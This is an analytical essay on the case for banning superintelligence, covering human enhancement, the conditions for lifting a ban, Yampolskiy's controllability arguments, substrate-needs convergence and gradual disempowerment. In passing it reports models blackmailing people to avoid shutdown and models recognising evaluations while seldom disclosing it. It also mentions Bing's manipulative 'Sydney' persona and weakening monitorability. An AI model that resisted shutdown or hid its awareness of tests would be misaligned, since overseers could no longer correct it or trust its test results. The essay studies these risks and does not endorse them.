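The website describes humans as "pre-aligned". It argues that enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and that the cleverest people alive today are about as kind as the rest. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in January 2026, in an online debate held by the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that many humans start out friendly and that you can tell whether you have made them smarter. By contrast, he said, getting "a little baby AI" to say the right things doesn't show that it will still be on your side once it is vastly smarter than you.

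However, nobody can read a human brain much better than they can read a neural network. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of the debate by a transhumanist who firmly supports building AI, asks "aren't we all black boxes?" and points out that even people we know well sometimes surprise us. That is a fair objection to anyone who distrusts AI only because it is opaque. But people trust each other because they have long experience of how humans behave, including very intelligent ones, and someone slightly cleverer than von Neumann would be only just outside that experience. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, whereas copies of one AI would all share any flaw it had.

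That experience includes plenty of clever people who abused power. The website accepts that enhanced researchers might try to seize power, and recommends choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. A participant in the MIRI discussion worried instead that humans are easily persuaded of strange beliefs and bad philosophy, and would need to become much wiser before anyone could trust them with godlike powers. Greater intelligence might help them become wiser, but nobody has shown that it would.

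There is much less reason to trust emulations. In the January debate, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" emulated people who modify one of their number, watch for changes, and carefully work their way up to greater intelligence. They would catch a sudden change of character but might miss a slow drift affecting all hundred, because the people judging the changes would be changing too. One commenter on MIRI's update opposed emulation altogether, because whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the people running on it. Another thought that after thousands of years of subjective experience and many edits, an emulated person would be a superintelligence with an untidy design.

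Enhancement might even increase the danger, since it takes clever people to build AGI. tsvibt (2025), who works on enhancement, defends it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* with the reversal test. The argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. The first premise is doubtful when the risk comes from AI, because a humanity with no gifted mathematicians or programmers would not have AI.

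tsvibt has a better argument in the difference between building AGI and aligning it. Developers can build AGI by trial and error, because their failures leave them alive to try again, but they have to align it correctly the first time. Alignment therefore depends more on good ideas, and extra brainpower should help it more. The essay also argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, and that smarter AI researchers would be quicker to see that they were building something lethal.

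Yudkowsky recognised the danger only after about five years of pursuing AI designs that he now thinks would have killed everyone. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement about the risk of extinction and kept building, so recognising the danger is evidently not enough to make people stop. Without a ban, enhanced people would probably join both sides of the race and make it end sooner.

### Two conditions for lifting the ban

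The best-known call for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban, neither of which involves enhanced humans. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

The statement doesn't specify what would satisfy either condition. The first requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it could be. Scientists might accept a theory of alignment and still doubt that a particular company would follow it. The condition also requires that superintelligence be built "controllably", which seems to exclude a benevolent superintelligence that nobody could overrule.

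Scientists could also agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether building superintelligence was safe. If every expert put the chance of extinction at 5%, someone using Bostrom's basic model for existing people would want to launch it at once, while a longtermist who expected further progress would want to wait. Häggström thinks the public would refuse even a 1% risk. The condition therefore needs to specify a maximum acceptable risk as well as whose opinion counts. If Yudkowsky is right that today's scientists can't tell a real solution from a bogus one, their consensus would be poor evidence of safety, and by his reasoning the ban should stay in force even after they agree.

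The public's approval is easier to measure, but someone has to decide which public to ask. A majority of Americans could not consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. Voters can reverse most policies, but nobody could recall a superintelligence after its launch, so a single favourable poll would be a weak basis for launching one. Companies would also have a strong incentive to campaign for approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on AGI or people would not let OpenAI build it.

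The public might also refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, which would make a conditional ban permanent. MIRI's leaders would then have supported an outcome they consider a catastrophe. Some signatories might welcome a permanent ban. An AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed the statement wrote in the technology magazine Stuff that it is "not a call for a temporary pause" but a call for a global ban, and that the goal of AI should be powerful tools, not autonomous superintelligence.

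### Showing safety without building the system

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that nobody could meet the first condition without breaking the ban. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he argued that researchers can't establish safety by speculation and have to build the system, or at least big parts of it, and study it under constraints. A conditional ban would therefore need an official body allowed to build what everyone else may not, perhaps a global cartel of governments. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already have armies and police.

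Ball objects more to the condition for lifting the ban than to the ban itself. In the online argument that followed the statement, he wrote that he would have stayed silent if it had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and that the "until proven safe" part worried him.

He also doubted that lawmakers could define superintelligence without banning things people want. He described a system that solves the open problems in mathematics, does a century of science in a decade, and reasons about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily pose the dangers Tegmark fears.

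Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator would list the harms that society won't accept, and each company would have to convince independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them, as drug companies do. Regulators could require drug trials without foreseeing exactly what thalidomide would do to babies. Any company could apply, so this arrangement needs no monopoly. Ball answered that regulators ask for positive claims about an aeroplane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that it will never crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that does almost everything. He also expected established industries to use the regulator to block competition from AI.

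The comparison with drugs partly supports Ball, because companies make a drug and test it on volunteers before anyone approves it. But a bad drug harms only those volunteers, while a superintelligence that escaped from its trial could harm everyone. Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, supports his argument better. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it must calculate that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that because they have a good theory of reactors, which they developed partly by running small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of minds.

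MIRI's route is an attempt to get one. The book's website cites Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. But in 1911, before he had the full theory, he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. He corrected the error through reasoning in 1915, four years before astronomers measured the effect. Brilliant people can evidently find their mistakes without an experiment, but alignment researchers would have to find every serious one before the launch.

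Researchers could instead study systems too weak to be dangerous and extrapolate, but models increasingly recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes more recent tests, which indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

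This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment, though it doesn't show that the models were hiding bad intentions, since a well-behaved model can also notice a test. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being misaligned. An aligned system always passes, while a misaligned one passes only when it suspects a test, which it does 80% of the time. A single pass then lowers the chance that the system is misaligned only to 44%. Twenty passes would lower it to about 1%, but only if a misaligned system's failures to suspect a test were random. A misaligned system that always suspected a test would pass every time.

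Looking inside the system might help. In the January debate, Yudkowsky compared doing so to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

### What PauseAI and Stop AI want after a halt

PauseAI, the larger of the two protest groups, wants a pause that lasts until people know how to build powerful AI safely and keep it under democratic control, which is close to the statement's two conditions. Stop AI wants a permanent halt, because it demands a proof of permanent safety that it believes nobody can give. If researchers announced in 2060 that they had solved alignment, PauseAI would have to ask whether the solution was sound and who would control the resulting AI. Stop AI would expect to find a mistake in the solution, and its supporters would presumably protest again.

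### Disagreement among transhumanists

Yudkowsky's opponents in the Humanity+ debate were Max More, the Oxford neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, all of whom he knew from the Extropian mailing list. None of them accepted that building superintelligence means everyone dies. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to "factual predictive differences" rather than differences of value.

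Most of the discussion was about predictions. More saw no reason why many AIs with different origins and training should all turn against humanity. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with one objective would. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This explains why varied goals don't make an AI kind, but More had also asked whether several AIs might have to compromise with each other. They might, but they could also divide the world among themselves and leave people out.

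Sandberg thought that layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. Five independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 100,000 times. But a superintelligence would look for places where the holes line up, so the failures would not be independent, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project criticizes Yudkowsky's metaphors, such as the AI that turns everything into paperclips, for treating "speculation as prediction". She favors "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to what the machines prefer.

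One way to test Yudkowsky's diagnosis is to suppose that he and More swapped forecasts. If More believed that a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, his concern for people dying of old age would give him no reason to want one. If Yudkowsky thought the risk negligible, he would presumably be as impatient as he was in 1997. So at the extremes, their predictions determine whether they would want a launch.

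At intermediate levels of risk, people who agree about the risk can still disagree about how long to wait, because their values differ. Max More argued that people are dying of ageing and that blocking AGI would lead to more deaths, and he feared that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a ban. Suppose he and a longtermist agreed that the risk from launching AGI was 20% and falling by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's basic model for people now alive, the best time to launch would be after eight months. On the longtermist calculation, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would be after almost 30 years.

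## The case that superintelligence can never be made safe

Both of those launch dates assume that research keeps making a launch safer. If research could never bring the risk below 50%, say, waiting would achieve nothing, and anyone who found a 50% risk unacceptable should want a permanent ban. Whether the risk can fall depends on which of three claims about alignment is true:

- Alignment is unsolved: nobody knows how to do it yet.
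- Alignment is too hard to solve in time: someone will launch a superintelligence before researchers work it out.
- Alignment is impossible: no amount of time or talent would be enough.

Safety justifies a permanent ban on superintelligence only if making it safe is impossible. A problem that is merely unsolved is a reason to wait, or to stop the race and get more time if it is too hard to solve in the time available. If a solution existed but people could never recognise it, it would in practice be no better than none.

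Hardly anyone disputes that alignment is unsolved, but Jan Leike, Boaz Barak and Ryan Greenblatt all describe it as a difficult problem that effort can reduce. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who works at Anthropic, reports that some simple additions to training nearly stopped models from blackmailing people or otherwise acting against them to avoid being shut down. He thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. But researchers could make those additions because they still understood what the models were doing, and Leike says nobody knows how to align systems whose actions people can't follow. Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), also sees alignment improving, though too slowly for the rising stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt, a researcher, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could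 cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

### Yampolskiy on control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the fullest case that superintelligence can never be made safe. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that it can't.

He illustrates the options with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it looks for a safe place first. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym because it has decided that they need the exercise. Yampolskiy argues that none of these arrangements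 can guarantee both safety and control.

His proof that explicit control is impossible uses the order "Disobey!" A machine can't obey it without disobeying, so it fails to carry out the order whatever it does. This shows that nothing, including a human soldier, can carry out every conceivable order, but a machine that answered that the order made no sense would endanger nobody. He argues against delegated control on the grounds that people would become like babies, well cared for but not in charge. That may be a good reason to refuse such an arrangement, but it doesn't show that the machine would harm anyone.

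Yampolskiy also argues that people could not fully understand or predict a superintelligence. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that no explanation of some decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, because anything simpler than the whole system leaves something out. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he gives a proof by contradiction that full prediction is impossible. Someone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

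But people don't need to predict every decision. Yampolskiy himself points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would try to win. They could also be certain that it would never move a rook diagonally. Safety depends on predictions like this one, about what a system won't do, and people can make some of them without matching the system's intelligence. If they can't check a superintelligence's plans step by step, they have to rely on its goals, which makes alignment necessary but not impossible.

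### What undecidability rules out

Yampolskiy's strongest formal evidence comes from computer science. Under Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. He also reproduces a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no method can detect every harmful program. For any program, one can write a second that runs the first and then harms someone if the first finishes. A method that could always detect harmful programs would therefore also reveal whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

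These results rule out a universal test, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Yampolskiy agrees that a program that only plays noughts and crosses can be fully verified. A regulator could also use a test that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and allow only systems shown to be safe. This would exclude many harmless systems, but no theorem forbids it. In practice, though, nobody has such a test for large neural networks, or even a usable definition of harm to put into one.

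Yampolskiy accepts that developers could in theory design a system they can verify, but he doubts that they will. A top machine-learning conference attracted about 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he put the chance that safety-minded researchers would build the first AGI at about 1%. If they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, it would be about 9%. Conference attendance is a crude guide, and the estimate assumes that anyone is free to build AGI. A law that allowed only verified designs would change the odds, so this part of his argument supports a conditional ban.

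Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. A self-improving AI might therefore be unable to prove that a successor with equally powerful logic is safe. The AI could still prove things about a successor that relied on weaker assumptions, or accept strong evidence short of proof, as mathematicians do when they trust ordinary arithmetic.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that claims of impossibility cover every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute them. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling of seeing no way to do something, and says he has only ever meant the second. He would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving alignment if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who think the problem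 is solvable, which is where a conditional ban already places it.

One part of Yampolskiy's case survives these objections. A proof about a program holds only if the computer and the world behave as the proof assumes, but hardware breaks and theories of physics can turn out to be wrong. No proof could therefore guarantee that a superintelligence is 100% safe. Yampolskiy also says that every security system eventually fails ("If your security system has not failed, just wait longer"), and he considers anything less than 100% safety insufficient when extinction is at stake.

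### How small a chance of failure is small enough

The yearly chance of losing control of a superintelligence accumulates like background risk. If it stays constant, control is certain to fail eventually, but if it falls quickly enough, control may last forever. The table shows the chance that control lasts for various periods.

| Yearly chance of failure | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A billion years |
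|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Always 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | almost 0 |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 94.9% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 80.8% |

In the fourth row, the yearly chances of failure are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10%. In the last row, the sum grows without limit, so control is certain to fail eventually, but it still has about a four-in-five chance of lasting a billion years.

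The chance of failure might fall because each year of operation exposes faults that engineers, or the system itself, can repair. Settlements around other stars might also survive a failure on Earth. But Yampolskiy predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more serious as systems grow more capable. If every upgrade carried a new 1% chance of disaster, and developers upgraded once a year, the first row would apply.

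A permanent ban is justified only if the risk from superintelligence exceeds the background risk that superintelligence would remove. Showing that the risk can never reach zero is not enough, because a world without superintelligence is also at risk.

People alive today might accept a larger risk than that. In Bostrom's simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left to live, which would rise to 1,400 after a successful launch. A 0.1% yearly chance that control later fails and kills everyone would cut the 1,400 years to just under 600, still far more than 40.

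### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentored, have an argument that the yearly chance of failure can't keep falling. They call it "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the physical material that a machine or an organism consists of. Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit, sets out these premises:

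1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its parts will end up growing or spreading more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
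6. Parts that serve their own persistence and growth gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.

The conclusion is that the machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable whatever values their makers gave them, even if nobody makes a mistake in alignment and the AI doesn't intend it.

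The claims about incomplete knowledge and unforeseen effects are hard to deny. Parts can change when a cosmic ray flips a bit, the system learns new code, or somebody connects old components in a new way. Petillo uses cancer as an analogy for the parts that start to spread. The immune system destroys most cancer cells, but some survive and kill the host.

Selection works only on differences that persist through copying, and computers copy far more accurately than cells do. Suppose a computer keeps seven copies of a file and restores them by majority vote every year. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, the chance that four have errors there in the same year is about one in 3 × 10²². In the discussion of Ellen's essay *The Control Problem*, a commenter argued that an aligned AI could use such methods to stay uncorrupted until the end of the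 universe.

Ellen replied that error correction works well for bits but less well for a large neural network or an automated economy, where errors are much harder to define. A learning system is also supposed to change. Error correction that would catch a flipped bit in a factory's software would not catch a newly learned purchasing rule that led the company to build slightly more factories than anybody needed.

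The argument therefore depends on the premise that no system can have enough control, and Ellen agrees that this is the main point of dispute. Petillo treats proving it as outside the scope of his summary. Ellen says there is formal reasoning behind it, but that readers first need to understand the argument's overall structure, and compares the difficulty to that of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Original proofs can be hard to follow, but other people have little reason to accept this one's conclusion until they can check it.

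Petillo argues intuitively by contrasting a gas with three bodies orbiting each other. Random movements in a gas cancel out, so its pressure is predictable, whereas small errors in measuring the positions of three orbiting bodies grow until any forecast is useless. He suggests that the world may be more like the three bodies. But control doesn't require a perfect forecast. Operators keep a spacecraft on course among many orbiting bodies by repeatedly measuring its position and correcting its path. Corrections must arrive before errors become too large, but an error that doubles every day, for example, grows by only 3% in an hour.

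Ellen objects that monitoring takes time, and that the monitors' own parts have side effects. Landry cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two fatal crashes. Controls do fail where nobody looked. But a machine ecosystem that was making the planet uninhabitable would have to use enormous amounts of energy and material, or release a lot of poison. An AI could notice that without tracking every circuit, but it would have to notice early and still be able to stop the growth.

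The claim of physical incompatibility is also weaker than it looks. Petillo notes that making silicon chips requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, yet chip factories operate near cities because the deadly conditions stay indoors. Ellen argues that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. If so, it can also run in the conditions people need. The machines' competitive advantage matters only if they have to compete with people for the same places and resources.

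Even if all the premises hold, the argument has exceptions. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it, but it applies the theory only to machines that could form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem. The theory would not cover a superintelligence that depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories, as long as its owners resisted the temptation to automate them. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen also excludes systems made of something like living tissue instead of standardised parts. Under the theory, selection need not make such superintelligences lethal, though they could be dangerous in other ways.

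A reader of Petillo's summary suggested that an aligned superintelligence would also understand the argument and shut itself down, like a villager who learns he is turning into a werewolf and kills himself to protect his neighbours. Petillo thought this might work while the system was still confined to a laboratory, but that once it had spread around the world, a shutdown might favour whichever parts resisted it.

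Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction. The reasons Ellen lists, such as how quickly machines can produce new components, don't yield that number. If an otherwise successful superintelligence killed everyone after exactly 500 years, people alive today would live about 420 more years on average, over ten times as long as they would without it. But a longtermist who expected humanity to last more than 500 years without superintelligence would prefer never to build it.

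### What an aligned superintelligence might reveal

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if alignment worked perfectly. In *ASI existential risk*, he worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. His main example is a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but a system that understands nature deeply enough to cure diseases would also be good at finding one. Similarly, quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons.

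An aligned system would refuse to help a doomsday cult make the virus, but Nielsen expects other people to build systems that don't refuse, because armies, some open-source developers and people who simply value the truth will want unrestricted answers. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars modifying an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. "Understand reality" is also a clearer target for developers than "understand reality but keep the dangerous parts secret", since people disagree about which parts are dangerous.

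The danger depends heavily on how many groups have access. Suppose 10,000 groups have access to an unrestricted system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. If only one group had access, the risk over a century would be 0.01%, though whoever held the only superintelligence might be dangerous in other ways.

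Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will develop defences as problems appear, with help from superintelligence. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example. People have lived with fire this way for millennia, though in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would produce new dangers too quickly for institutions to adapt, and that some might be too difficult to defend against. He has the same worry about enhancing human intelligence, so his argument also counts against MIRI's preferred route to alignment.

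Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that a single superintelligence might come to dominate the world. It could then stop anybody from building an unrestricted rival, and its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies already have commercial reasons to pursue. He wants more people to work on governance, on defences outside the companies, or on slowing AI down, but admits he doesn't know whether any of this would be enough. His argument shows that alignment alone doesn't make a superintelligence safe to release, but a permanent ban follows only if no institutions could ever manage what a superintelligence might reveal.

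### Whether safety research adds to the danger

Nielsen also thinks much alignment work has made matters worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to superintelligence. In his view, researchers reduced some risks but hastened the arrival of systems that are dangerous whether or not people control them.

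Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, argues in the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that efforts to make AI safer do harm, because they encourage companies to carry on in the hope that someone will find a real solution in time. Hunt agrees with Yampolskiy that any safety measure will be imperfect, and expects a superintelligence to exploit every gap, however small. Leike replied to Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect but that some things are "good enough". Yampolskiy also disagreed with Hunt, saying that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

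The value of such an improvement depends on how much the research also encourages people to build superintelligence. Suppose it raises the chance that someone does so from 50% to 60%. On Yampolskiy's figures, and ignoring every other danger, the research would then lower humanity's chance of survival from 50.5% to 41.2%. If it instead raised the chance that a launch goes well from 50% to 90%, the chance of survival would rise from 75% to 94%. Hunt's complaint is therefore strongest for people who already think alignment is almost hopeless.

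Hunt proposes a worldwide pause on developing the most powerful models while people debate AI safety. If governments could enforce it, the pause would address much of the complaint, because researchers could keep studying alignment without giving companies a reason to launch sooner.

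## The case against building even a safe superintelligence

Suppose researchers use such a pause to solve alignment, and a company can now build a superintelligence that follows instructions, hides nothing and will not kill anyone by mistake. Some people would still oppose building it because they worry about who would control it, what would happen to people who were no longer needed, or what would be left for anyone to do. Others would question who had given the company permission to build it.

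### Whom it would obey

An aligned system might pursue what its makers want or what humanity wants. The difference matters little while nobody can build either kind, because everyone wants to survive. It matters a great deal once somebody can, because a superintelligence that obeys its makers would cure malaria or run a police state, whichever they ordered.

Rulers have always needed other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have to staff their security forces with people, who can refuse orders or let the government fall. An army of aligned machines would do neither, and a dictator with a cure for ageing might stay in power forever. Solving alignment could even make a takeover more likely, because until it is solved, a would-be dictator has good reason not to launch a system that might kill him too.

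Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes an early version of this worry in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. The passage, which troubled Joy, is by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that if people kept control of machines that could do everything better than they could, a tiny elite would hold that control and everyone else would be superfluous. A kind elite would keep the rest healthy and occupied with hobbies, but no freer than domestic animals. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

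The obvious remedy is to align the system with humanity as a whole, but humanity may not have a single preference for it to follow. Suppose people disagree about whether to preserve life roughly as it is, enhance human beings, or fill space with digital minds:

- A third prefer preservation, then enhancement, then digital minds.
- A third prefer enhancement, then digital minds, then preservation.
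- A third prefer digital minds, then preservation, then enhancement.

Two-thirds of people then prefer preservation to enhancement, two-thirds prefer enhancement to digital minds, and two-thirds prefer digital minds to preservation. Whatever the system did, a large majority would rather it did something else. Condorcet, whom Bostrom counts among transhumanism's forerunners, described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Greater intelligence doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to choose a voting rule, and with preferences like these, the winner depends on the rule.

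Democracies cope with the problem by making decisions provisional, so the losers can try again in a few years. A superintelligence that several institutions could each overrule, and whose instructions were regularly reviewed, would be far less objectionable than one that carried out a single group's wishes forever. The concern about power is therefore mostly a reason to build superintelligence differently. It is a reason never to build it only if two conditions both hold: no company or government would accept such limits once it was strong enough to ignore them, and the likely tyranny would be worse than the dangers of going without superintelligence.

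### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. AI that is better and cheaper than people would end that dependence on human work and weaken the influence people have as voters and consumers. This could happen even if every individual system did exactly what its user asked.

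In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. Companies that insist on human managers and workers will lose business to companies that don't. Firms and students will also stop investing in skills that machines are about to acquire, which will hasten the change. As wages disappear, people will depend on what they own or what the state gives them.

People might still get richer for a while. If human incomes grew tenfold while the economy grew a thousandfold, people's share of it would fall to a hundredth of its former size. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI-run companies then bid up the price of land and energy a hundredfold, people could afford only a tenth as much of either as they can now, despite their higher incomes, which would be absolute disempowerment. Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, expected robot industries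 to price humans out of existence in a completely free market, though he thought taxing the robots might support people in style for a long time.

The argument about culture treats ideas and customs as competitors that spread from person to person. Harmful ones have always existed, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if machines can create beliefs and pass them on to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model act like Sydney. Nobody came to much harm, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce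 it.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has historically given them a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. It might also have machines that could predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted laws that no voter, and perhaps no politician, could understand.

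The comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, though it now earns a great deal from oil, so good institutions can evidently survive some loss of dependence on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run its army and courts, and there is no precedent for a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A government could prevent poverty by paying everyone an income from AI profits, but people would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That is a personal judgement, and most of the steps leading to that outcome have no precedent.

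*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind because they assume that progress in AI will continue uninterrupted. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it doesn't count against a ban, since supporters of a ban want to interrupt that progress.

Transhumanists reply that aligned AI could protect human choice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest "delegates", AI systems that would represent each person's interests faithfully and stay competitive. Someone who couldn't understand a new tax law could rely on a delegate that did. This would help a good deal if everyone's delegate were about equally capable. But a delegate that had to consult its owner before every step would lose to one that didn't, so people, like companies, would face pressure to stop checking their AI's decisions.

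A single aligned superintelligence could end that pressure by limiting how much anyone was allowed to automate, but its controller would then hold the kind of power that the first objection was about. Distributing superintelligence widely would make tyranny less likely but competition fiercer. Some arrangement in between may work, but nobody has designed one, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

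They want governments to measure how much influence people still have, require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenues to pay for human participation, but they don't ask for a ban on AI. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accepted them would fall behind countries that didn't. If every such measure fails, their argument supports never building superintelligence. But a ban that left AGI legal would not prevent the process they describe, which needs only AI that replaces most human work.

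### The reversal test

Opponents of a safe superintelligence may simply prefer what they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a test for this bias, which tsvibt applies to human enhancement. The paper cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a poor one, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with a poor supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% wanted to pay for the better one.

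Applied to AI, the test concerns society's problem-solving ability. Opponents of superintelligence think a vast increase would be bad. Few of them would welcome a decrease, such as slower computers or less able medical researchers, so they seem to need to explain why the present level happens to be the best. Stop AI doesn't need to, because it would welcome a decrease, as it wants to destroy today's leading models.

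Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that an opponent might give, and reject all four when applied to human intelligence. The explanations are somewhat stronger when applied to superintelligence.

- **Evolution.** If a quantity has had a long time to adapt to its surroundings, its present level may be about right. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution favours reproduction over welfare, and that conditions have changed. The same is true of institutions, which survive by competing and not by making people happy. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that needing people keeps institutions from becoming much worse.
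- **Transition costs.** A change may be worth making in principle but too disruptive in practice. Bostrom and Ord point out that the disruption happens once and the benefits last. Retraining and unemployment would be costs of this kind, but a permanent loss of political power wouldn't be.
- **Risk.** Uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected harm is greater than the expected gain. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour. It also would not have foreseen that no *Australopithecus* would be left.
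- **Person-affecting ethics.** A radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were. Bostrom and Ord reply that children also change profoundly and nobody regrets that they grow up. A safe superintelligence could leave people's minds alone, so this explanation counts only against plans to merge with it.

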